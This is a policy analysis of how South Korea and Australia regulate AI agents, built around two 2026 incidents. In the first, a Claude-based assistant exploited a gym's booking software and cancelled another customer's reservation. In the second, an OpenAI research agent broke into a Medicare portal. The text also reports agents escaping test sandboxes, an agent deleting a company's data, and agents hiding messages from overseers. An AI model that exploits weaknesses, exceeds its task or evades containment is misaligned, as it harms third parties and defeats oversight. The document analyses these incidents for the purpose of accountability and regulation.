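On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 others introduced the bill most relevant to agents. It would require operators to define in advance what an agent is authorised to do, and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can result from connecting it to outside systems. These requirements are close to the first part of Singapore's framework, but they would be legally binding. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine others proposed a bill that would let the government designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The government could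 presumably designate such a model even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

Other bills would require public bodies to run security checks before using AI, and would classify AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. One would split the labelling duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add labels for people. By early August, none of the nine bills had moved past committee or public notice.

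The successful amendments mainly promote AI. Since July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Another amendment makes more data from government projects available for AI training (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, October 2026).

On 6 November, the presidential AI council adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. Members of the National Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. Under the framework, ministries should first try to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, and propose a separate statute only if that would not work (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security are exempt because the Act does not cover them. Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, said the aim was to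 make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

South Korea has thus adopted much the same rule that Australia gave as its reason for having no general AI law. Unlike Australia's, South Korea's existing laws now include one, so the bill on agents' authority fits the framework in form. It fits less well in substance because the council also wants to clarify companies' present duties before adding new ones. The council would support fast legislation if misuse of AI posed a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law could not handle, but that condition may not be met until there is a serious accident.

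Even if the bill passes, it may not cover the companies that decide what an agent can do. It applies to operators, and a shop that uses an agent to order its own stock counts as a user. Unless the National Assembly or the ministry changes that definition, the supplier would have to define the agent's authority, but the shop could still give the agent an unlimited budget.

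## What duties on deployers can and cannot prevent: two incidents in Australia

If the hardware shop's agent orders four hundred tins of paint, the shop is obviously to blame, because it could have set a spending limit. No one was so obviously to blame in two incidents that became public in Australia in 2026. In each, an agent got past the controls on a computer system whose owner had never agreed to deal with it. One agent was a private person's assistant, and the other was a research agent inside OpenAI. No Australian organisation had deployed either agent.

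### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, wanted to get into a popular Pilates class. According to Fox News, he was experimenting with OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that IMDA advises firms to keep away from sensitive data, running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not properly enforce some of its rules, and booked classes several weeks beyond the normal limit.

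Later, Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the software let users cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the customer at the top of the list, which moved Bird up to third. He immediately told the agent to undo the change, but it replied that it could not put the other customer back.

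ABC News reported the case on 10 August. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, since the Medicare breach was not yet public. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked it to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but conflicts with what the user meant. The agent also treated a question as an instruction, since Bird had only asked whether a move was possible.

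### Who could have prevented the cancellation

Bird could have required the agent to get his approval before changing any reservation. This would probably have worked if the agent's request had made clear that the reservation belonged to someone else. He could also have told the agent not to exploit security weaknesses, but that would have been less reliable.

The usual advice to give agents narrow permissions would have helped less, because the agent needed Bird's gym account to do its job and the booking software let that account cancel anyone's place. The Australian Signals Directorate tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most people would have considered booking a Pilates class such a task. Bird also knew far more about AI than the average gym member.

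The gym apparently relied on another company's booking software, so it could not add the missing check itself. But it could have asked the supplier about security testing before signing up. Once it knew what had happened, it could also have restored the customer's place by hand.

The booking-software company could have prevented the cancellation by letting each account cancel only its own reservations. This ordinary security measure would also stop a dishonest human. But weaknesses like this are common, and many have survived because few people bothered to look for them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents might find and exploit them quickly and on a large scale.

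That leaves the companies and volunteers who built the agent. An agent combines a model with a "harness", the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. OpenClaw's developers could have made their harness pause for approval by default before any action that changes a record on someone else's website, much as Tencent's coding agent does before it edits a file. Anthropic could have trained Claude more thoroughly not to exploit a weakness it finds during an ordinary task. Such training would help protect third parties from every product that uses the model, and neither Bird nor the gym could have done it.

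Several parties could therefore have prevented the harm, but none was a deployer. Bird was a consumer, and the gym was the agent's target.

### The Medicare portal

The second agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It was researching public spending on medicines as part of a test. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. It got past the site's controls and retrieved both public and non-public material.

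Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tip-offs from the public |
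| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the central cyber-security officials learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Albanese makes it public |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologises to the parliamentary inquiry |

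OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know the breach had happened. It found out only by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, after its agents had attacked other companies' systems in July. It then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better.

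The news then took nine days to get from Services Australia to the centre of government. Finance Minister Katy Gallagher said OpenAI should have used a more direct channel, which is fair, since a public inbox is a poor place for such a warning. But Services Australia's security team had read the email by the second day, so a duty on developers to report quickly would not have prevented the delay inside the government.

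### What the agent reached

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, other personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government said the agent had not reached individual medical claims, bank details or medical histories (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Albanese said there was no evidence of harm.

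Much of this account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have had little chance to check it. In September, investigators had not yet tested it (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). In November, the government published the recommendations of its review but not the findings.

Mitchell said the agent had also interacted with three other government websites, including those of the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, without breaching them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice from OpenAI about a sixth Australian government site. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

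Sparke Helmore describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. An Anthropic model reached the internet from a partner's test environment, amid a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access, and compromised the systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent had escaped its own test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Medicare breach was therefore not an isolated event, although all these cases involved internal tests and may reveal little about products with normal safeguards.

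### An agent without a deployer

Nobody in Australia had bought the research agent, configured it or given it a task. OpenAI had trained the model, set the assignment and decided how much of the internet the agent could reach. It also controlled the permissions, checkpoints and logs that a deployer would normally manage. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes the model as a "non-public OpenAI model", so no Australian firm could have tested it or refused to use it.

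Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would also have made the research task impossible, because it required the internet. OpenAI could instead have let the agent read saved copies of web pages, limited it to approved sites, or had separate software block suspicious requests. It could also have monitored the agent closely enough to notice the breach in June.

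Services Australia had some control too, because it ran the website. Gallagher said the government would speed up its work on older sites, including this one. That work is worth doing whatever happens to AI law, since a criminal could have found the same weakness. But a government with thousands of old web pages will not fix them all before an agent finds a weakness in one, and there seems little reason for the site's owner to bear the whole responsibility when that happens.

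### Why no penalty followed

The offences in Australia's Criminal Code that come closest to covering the Medicare breach are unauthorised access to restricted data (section 478.1) and unauthorised modification of data (section 477.2). The agent did something like both, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a person or company intended and knew. The modification offence also requires recklessness about impairing data or access to it, which would be hard to prove from one small test file.

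In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". A prosecutor must show that the people or company that ran the agent had the intent or knowledge required. Hattie thought this would be very difficult if the agent acted in ways they neither directed nor foresaw, though he could not say whether anyone had committed an offence.

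The Criminal Code may offer a way around this, because it lets a court attribute intention to a company whose senior managers permitted an offence or whose culture tolerated it. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by giving agents with few safeguards access to the internet. But the Medicare breach came a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the company could reply that it had not expected such behaviour. Evidence of what its staff expected would mostly be in internal records abroad, and Sparke Helmore, writing before the Medicare case became public, predicted that cross-border evidence would be a problem.

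Privacy law helped even less. The Privacy Act requires organisations that hold personal information to take reasonable steps to protect it, so this duty fell on Services Australia, not the intruder. Individuals can sue for a serious invasion of privacy, but the agent apparently reached no personal information, so nobody has an obvious claim. If it had reached patients' records, the patients would still have had to show that OpenAI acted intentionally or recklessly. Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could get the evidence to show this.

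The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not publicly given a legal reason. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists suggested in November that OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The most likely explanation is that intention is difficult to prove.

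Walsh wanted a prosecution anyway, and said the company's officers should be accountable for "woeful" security. Dana McKay, a technology academic at RMIT University, said that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent. She also objected to calling the model "misaligned", because companies build these models to overcome obstacles. These are good reasons to punish carelessness, which the existing offences do not do. The government is now considering an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model.

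The requirement of intention also protects ordinary users. Bird asked a question, tried to reverse what the agent did, and had it draft a report of the weakness for the software company. Few people would want him prosecuted as a hacker. Dropping the requirement for everyone would put consumers at risk of prosecution for agent actions they never saw, so any offence of carelessness would be better confined to companies that develop or run agents.

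### The two incidents under the four approaches

None of the four approaches would certainly have prevented both incidents.

| Approach | Gym waiting list | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Advises approval for irreversible actions, but addresses firms, not consumers | Advises isolation and monitoring, with no penalty for ignoring the advice |
| Existing law | May require the gym or its supplier to secure customers' data | Punishes intentional access; requires Services Australia to protect personal information |
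| General AI law, as in South Korea | No duties for Bird; notice and labels for a supplier | Perhaps safety duties, if the model is large enough |
| Duties on the foreign developer | Perhaps tests of how the model behaves when it meets a barrier | Security during development and rapid notice, as planned |

Singapore's framework contains the best practical advice on the gym case. A firm that followed IMDA's advice to attempt forbidden actions before launch might have discovered that its agent would interfere with other people's bookings, if its testers had thought to try that. The framework would help less with OpenAI's research, because staff could not usefully approve actions across billions of runs. Software limits would be more realistic, but a company in a hurry to finish its tests could decide not to add them.

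The booking-software company was best able to prevent the gym incident, and the Privacy Act may already have required it to add the missing check. A waiting list with names on it is personal information, which organisations covered by the Act must take reasonable steps to protect from unauthorised changes. The gym may have had the same duty even if it is small, because the Act's small-business exemption does not cover health service providers that hold health information, and the privacy regulator lists gyms among these providers. But the regulator is unlikely to investigate one lost place in a Pilates class.

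No sector regulator was responsible for the agent in either case. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* argues more generally that Australia's medicines and aviation regulators are suited to AI in their own fields, but that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. A bank in Services Australia's position would at least have had to notify APRA of a material incident within 72 hours of learning about it, but Services Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI's email.

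The Korean AI Basic Act would treat Bird as a user, with no duties. The supplier of his agent would have to tell him that he was using AI, but he already knew that, and gym classes are not among the Act's high-impact fields. The Medicare agent is harder to classify. Health care and public services are high-impact fields, but OpenAI was not offering an AI service in either. If the model's training passed 10²⁶ calculations, OpenAI might have had to assess and reduce the model's risks from development onwards. Even then, it is unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that breaks into a Korean website from abroad, because the Act applies to conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users.

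Only duties on the developer would clearly cover the research agent before its release. Australia's planned rules would include security controls during development and rapid notification, though Albanese did not directly say whether the June breach would have violated them. The rules would do less for the customer who lost her place at the gym, because even if a developer managed its model's most serious risks quite well, the model might still occasionally exploit a badly built booking site.

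### When agents from different organisations meet

Both incidents involved one agent and an ordinary website. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has studied what happens when the other side also uses an agent. It wrote the report on multi-agent systems that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and released in August 2026. The department says the report is the first publication of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

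Gradient distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs several agents to process claims. Under "federated governance", organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. In "open environments", agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

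The hardware shop could face all three situations. If its own stock and pricing agents work against each other, it can test them together and change either one. Suppose it joins an ordering platform where ten shops' agents compete for a supplier's last drills. Each agent might place extra orders early and cancel them later to improve its shop's chance of getting some. The supplier would see a surge in demand and raise its prices. Each shop could check its own logs and find that its agent had followed instructions.

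The shop could tell its agent to stop, but it would then lose drills to the other nine. The platform is better placed to act, for example by charging for cancellations. On the open internet, there may be no platform to do this. If thousands of customers' shopping agents reserve drills on the shop's website and then abandon the reservations, the shop can limit reservations per visitor, but it may not be able to tell which agents belong to the same person.

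Gradient also examines more unusual failures, such as agents that hide messages to one another in ordinary text, and groups of agents that act too quickly for people to review their actions. It acknowledges gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail, and warns that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last. Its central argument, which does not depend on these cases, is that a firm controls only its own agents, so it cannot by itself fix a problem that arises between them and someone else's.

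The report identifies who can act on each risk and where no existing party can, but it makes no policy recommendations. It covers interactions between agents and treats single-agent failures only as background, so it does not settle who was responsible in the gym or Medicare cases. It does suggest that a law aimed only at deployers will become less adequate as agents do more business with each other.

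Deployers can still prepare. Solomon advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and points of escalation before their agents interact, and to assume that an agent connected to strangers might be attacked or manipulated. The shop could agree such rules with its main supplier, but it has nobody to negotiate with when an anonymous agent arrives on its website.

### The failures that deployers control

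Defenders of duties on deployers can reasonably reply that most everyday failures happen because somebody gave an agent too much access or did not watch what it was doing, and that deployers control both. It is rare for an unreleased research agent to break into a government website, and even the gym case was unusual enough to make international news.

A case at the American company PocketOS supports this argument. Its agent deleted the company's data from Railway, a service that hosts software. Good Morning America reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told the American network ABC News that the agent held a token (in effect, a password for software) with full permissions. A token that could not delete the live data would have prevented the loss. Railway restored the data from backups within 30 minutes of Cooper speaking to PocketOS. Deployers can also insist on backups as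 a precaution.

Even here, Railway shared the fault with the deployer, PocketOS. Cooper said the agent had used an old connection that lacked Railway's normal delay before deletion. Railway could have added that delay, just as the booking-software company could have added its missing check. But PocketOS could have restricted the token without waiting for Railway to improve its product.

The other controls are also familiar. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Some of these reduce the damage even if the fault lies in the model. If the shop's refund agent cannot pay out more than $500 a day, the shop's daily loss stays within that limit whether the cause is a bad instruction, a dishonest customer or a flaw in training. Such limits are the best argument for starting with deployers,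 because nobody has to understand the model to enforce them.

Most agent failures probably come from permissions and oversight, but this is a judgement, as nobody seems to have counted failures by cause. The public record exaggerates the share of dramatic cases, because a shop whose agent refunds the wrong customer rarely tells a journalist and may not keep logs that would reveal the mistake. OpenAI, by contrast, had records of billions of runs to search.

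However, limits inside a deployer's own systems do not necessarily protect other people. A cap on refunds does not stop an agent with a browser from exploiting a weakness on a supplier's website. To prevent that, the shop would also have to restrict which sites the agent can visit and what it can do there, which would make the agent less useful. A refund limit protects the shop's own money, but a break-in would mainly harm the supplier and its customers. The shop therefore has less reason to add these restrictions unless the law makes it responsible for what its agent does to others.

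## Duties on frontier developers as a condition of entry: Australia's 2026 plan

No Australian organisation had deployed the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal, so duties on Australian deployers could not have stopped it. On 10 November 2026 the government announced a plan to bind the companies that make the models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's release, *New Australian AI Safety and Security Protections*, sets out six obligations for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia and a new regulator to enforce them. None of this is law yet, though some press coverage suggests it is. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) ran under a headline that Australia "legislates" the duties, but the article put the legislation in early 2027.

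### Why bind the developer

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made the general argument two months earlier in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It objected that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent harm. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent that harm. The hardware shop is an example of a weaker deployer, since it has to accept its supplier's terms and cannot see how the model was trained.

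Duties on developers also make sense because a few companies train the models behind most agents, while many thousands of firms and consumers use them. If a model tends to exploit badly built websites, the developer can correct this once for every agent built on the model. Otherwise each user has to block the behaviour separately, and most will not know that it exists. But the developer does not know how much a shop using its model can afford to refund in a day. Duties on developers therefore make most sense as an addition to the limits that deployers set.

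The government was already moving this way before it disclosed the breach. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* took Albanese's July speech on AI as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. On 18 September, the journalist cmwlsn welcomed the inclusion of safety arrangements for frontier models in the consultation on the planned Australian Standards for AI (*AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

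The Australian government has promised a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on companies already doing business in the country. It has not proposed that developers such as OpenAI obtain a licence before they start, as a bank must, so "condition of entry" describes the plan only loosely.

### The six obligations

The plan applies to frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A statute will need a more precise definition. Parliament could copy the computing thresholds in other countries' laws, which are easy to apply but miss smaller models that become dangerous when given tools and time. It could instead let the regulator designate companies, which is more flexible but gives developers less warning.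 Parliament also has to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's open model counts as a developer.

The first obligation is to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. For a research agent, compliance could mean restricting its internet access, monitoring what it does, and being able to halt it quickly. A company would also need to protect the model from theft. The words "throughout development" matter most because the Medicare agent was an experimental model that OpenAI never released, so a bill covering only models on sale in Australia would not apply to it.

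Developers would also have to identify and manage serious risks from their models. In practice, a company would decide what test results would be unacceptable, test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack or evade its controls, and add safeguards or delay the release if the results are unacceptable. The government has not said which risks count as serious or who decides whether a safeguard is good enough. If each developer chooses its own limits, the duty may require little more than keeping good records.

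The third obligation is to allow independent evaluation. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the assessments. A developer would presumably have to give the institute access to a model and enough information to test it. It is undecided whether this must happen before release, whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, and what happens after a bad result. An evaluator who finds a serious fault after release can warn people, but a regulator can keep the model off the market only if the law gives it that power.

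Rapid notification of incidents is the obligation most clearly connected to the Medicare case. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government has not defined "rapidly". A 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's internal record of the breach, would have moved the warning from 10 September to about 15 August.

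Such a deadline would not have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. If the deadline ran from when a company should have noticed a breach, the company would have a reason to monitor its agents, but a court would have to decide what a competent company would have noticed among billions of runs. A specific monitoring requirement under the first obligation would be easier to enforce. The law also needs a reporting threshold, because models often disobey instructions in small ways and a regulator that received every example would struggle to find the break-ins.

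The fifth obligation, to maintain and publish a safety and security framework, is the easiest to meet. A framework is a company's own account of the dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them, and the largest developers already publish one. The duty's value depends on whether the regulator can penalise a company for breaking its promises or for promising too little.

Finally, developers would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. This addresses the concern behind Industry Minister Tim Ayres's 2025 warning against a "set and forget" law. A regulator could add a rule, such as one on agents that create other agents, without waiting for Parliament. Developers will want to know how much notice they would get and whether they could challenge a new rule.

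Penalties are also unsettled. The regulator could penalise companies that breach the safety and security duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly, but ministers have given no amounts. One model is Australia's Privacy Act, where the maximum penalty for serious breaches is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of a company's turnover during the breach.

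The safeguards may not cover agents that run abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), they will bind AI companies "when operating in Australia". OpenAI operates there because it sells ChatGPT to Australians, but the Medicare agent worked for OpenAI's researchers. A duty on the company could cover everything it develops, wherever it runs, while a duty on its Australian services would not. The first would be much more useful, although Australian officials would still need evidence from another country to enforce it. Neither clearly covers a developer with no Australian business whose open model somebody else runs.

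### What developers already owe elsewhere

The European Union, California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and most of the large American developers have signed it. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

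| Subject | Australia (planned) | EU AI Act and code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Most technologically advanced" | Generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶, with most duties limited to developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Serious risks | Identify and manage them | Assess and reduce them | Explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks |
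| Outside evaluation | Mandatory access | Expected under the code, with exceptions; the European Commission can also run its own | Disclosure of any use of outside evaluators |
| Deadline for notice | "Rapidly" | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; faster if lives are in danger |
| Framework | Published | Required under the code; a summary may be published | Published |
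| Maximum fine | Undecided | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, in New York |

Australia's plan would therefore repeat much of what other jurisdictions already require. A developer that has written a safety framework for California and a risk assessment for the EU could probably submit much the same documents to Australia. South Korea also requires safety measures for the largest models but sets no deadline for reporting accidents.

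Incident-reporting duties overlap much less. California's law mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on major harm. Even if one of these laws had applied, OpenAI would have reported to Californian or EU officials, who may have had no duty to tell Australia. An Australian reporting rule would give the government information it cannot count on getting through foreign laws.

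Australia could also add security duties. Laws on frontier models focus particularly on preventing people from breaking in and stealing the model, but in June the model itself broke into someone else's system. The EU's code and California's law do cover models that escape control, but mainly as a source of severe or catastrophic harm. Australia could require containment measures for much less serious failures.

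*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published eight days after the Australian announcement, lists gaps in British AI law. Australia's six obligations address several of them, including access to models, independent verification and incident reporting. But they have no explicit equivalent of two other items on the list, a power to stop and stronger safeguards before a company irreversibly releases a model by publishing its weights.

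### The rapid review

Albanese also released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review with the security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The review's terms of reference, which the department published in September, covered reporting thresholds, the duties of AI firms during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents. The government accepted every recommendation but withheld the findings behind them. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

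Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Accepting the recommendation commits the government only to considering such reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no duty and has no start date. The separate list of six obligations is firmer because it includes rapid notification.

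Recommendation 4 concerns protection for those who disclose an incident or a near miss. The reviewers compared it to Australia's "limited use" rules for cyber incidents. Under those rules, a company that tells the national cyber-security authorities about an attack gets some assurance that regulators will not use the information against it. Regulators can still investigate and obtain the same facts by other means, so the company is not immune. For AI, protection could encourage a developer to report an agent that tried and failed to enter a government site. No victim would otherwise know about the attempt, and the next one might succeed. The recommendation covers disclosures by developers and "others", which could include employees who report their own company.

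Under Recommendation 8, the most ambitious, officials are to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model, the model's behaviour amounted to "harmful conduct", and the company had not taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to prove knowledge or intent, a requirement that was the main obstacle to charging OpenAI. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", Bot Mutiny reports.

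Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The drafters of the AI offence have to decide whether to put the burden of proof on the company in the same way. The wording of recommendation 8 could instead leave a prosecutor to prove that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, with most of the evidence on OpenAI's own servers. The drafters also have to decide what counts as "harmful conduct" by a model, which, unlike bribery, is not well defined. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, and a court might not consider the breach harmful at all.

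The offence would also be awkward to apply when several companies build an agent. In the gym case, only Anthropic is clearly a company responsible for developing the model, even if an approval step in OpenClaw would have been the better precaution.

Recommendations 4 and 8 could also conflict. A company that reports an incident promptly may give prosecutors the first evidence of its own offence. Companies will be reluctant to report without enough legal protection, but too much would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. One reasonable compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report itself, let them gather other evidence, and punish concealment more heavily than the original failure.

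Several other recommendations address the government's own weaknesses through AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems exposed to the public internet. These measures could help sooner than the bill because agencies can start them without Parliament. Another recommendation is that agencies responsible for national crisis plans report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

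### The parliamentary committee

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence gave the government its interim advice on 12 October, in a letter to Albanese. Its most unusual proposal was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. Such an expert might not have noticed the Medicare breach in June, since OpenAI's own staff missed it, but one with access to the security team's records in August could have alerted Australia about a month before OpenAI did. The November plan relies instead on outside evaluation and companies' own notices.

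The committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This condition is narrower than the government's because it gives Australia a say only over companies that want to use its land and electricity, not over models trained overseas and sold in Australia. In its final report in November, the committee kept the idea of conditions on companies that train advanced models locally, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The committee also supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already promised, and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI.

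### Objections to the plan

Ayres argued against duplication in December 2025, when he defended the decision to have no general AI law. He was concerned about overlap between Australian regulators, but the argument applies equally to overlap with EU and Californian rules. A developer's safety staff could spend their time rewriting one risk assessment for four governments. Australia can avoid most of this by accepting documents written for the EU or California where they cover the same ground, and limiting its own requirements to incident notices and access to models. The rapid review's terms of reference mention work on common international standards for incident reporting, which would help if other countries agree to them.

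Expertise is a harder problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Part of the government's answer is to recommend that the AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. That is a sensible start, but it doesn't provide any funding. Until the institute has enough skilled staff, the regulator may have to rely on developers' own test results to judge their compliance.

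The Productivity Commission has warned that badly designed AI rules could slow adoption, and Albanese said in July that legislating for every possible risk could drive investment away. The government now argues that its framework will attract investment by building trust. There is little evidence for either view of this plan, because nobody knows yet what it will cost. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for mandatory reporting is mildly reassuring, but reporting is probably one of the cheapest of the six duties. Copyright may matter more to a company deciding whether to train models in Australia. The government refused both companies an exemption that would have let them train on Australian work without negotiating licences, and The Express Tribune says this dispute was already causing friction before the Medicare breach added to it.

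Toby Walsh, the University of New South Wales AI researcher who wanted OpenAI prosecuted, doubts that fines can work because AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He is right about small fixed fines. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue. The EU's limit of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for the same company, enough to concern its board. A fine tied to worldwide revenue would therefore answer much of Walsh's objection, if Australia could collect it.

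Walsh proposes making the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. The "failure to prevent" offence, as the review describes it, would not do this, because it applies to the company, and the usual punishment for a convicted company is another fine. The drafters could extend penalties for egregious non-compliance to executives, but they would then have to decide how much an executive in San Francisco would need to have known about one agent among billions of runs to be liable. A similar question made the Medicare case hard to prosecute.

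## Testing imported models: safety institutes and access agreements

Australia plans to make frontier developers open their models to independent evaluation. How much evaluators can find depends on what the developers let them see.

### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a safety institute uses a model as any paying customer would. It could set up an agent to answer a shop's customers, for example, and record every step. This can reveal whether the agent leaks data, follows instructions hidden in an email, or behaves worse in Korean than in English. The institute needs no special permission, but the developer can change the model the next day or close the account. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

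Customers also see a model only with its safeguards on. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester with customer access cannot tell whether it could have helped. A developer that gives testers deeper access before release can supply a version that does not refuse, or let them examine the model's internal workings. These tests can reveal dangerous skills while the developer still has time to add safeguards. Open models are a partial exception because anyone can download the weights and study the internals without the developer's permission, but by then the developer can no longer recall the model.

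The third level is access to the developer's internal records, such as logs of training and test runs. Only these records could have revealed the Medicare breach early, because the agent ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known if the company had not emailed Services Australia (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

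Searching such records is expensive. OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. The Australian institute's average annual budget would pay for about ten days of this. A small institute therefore has to rely on the developer to search, and can at best check samples.

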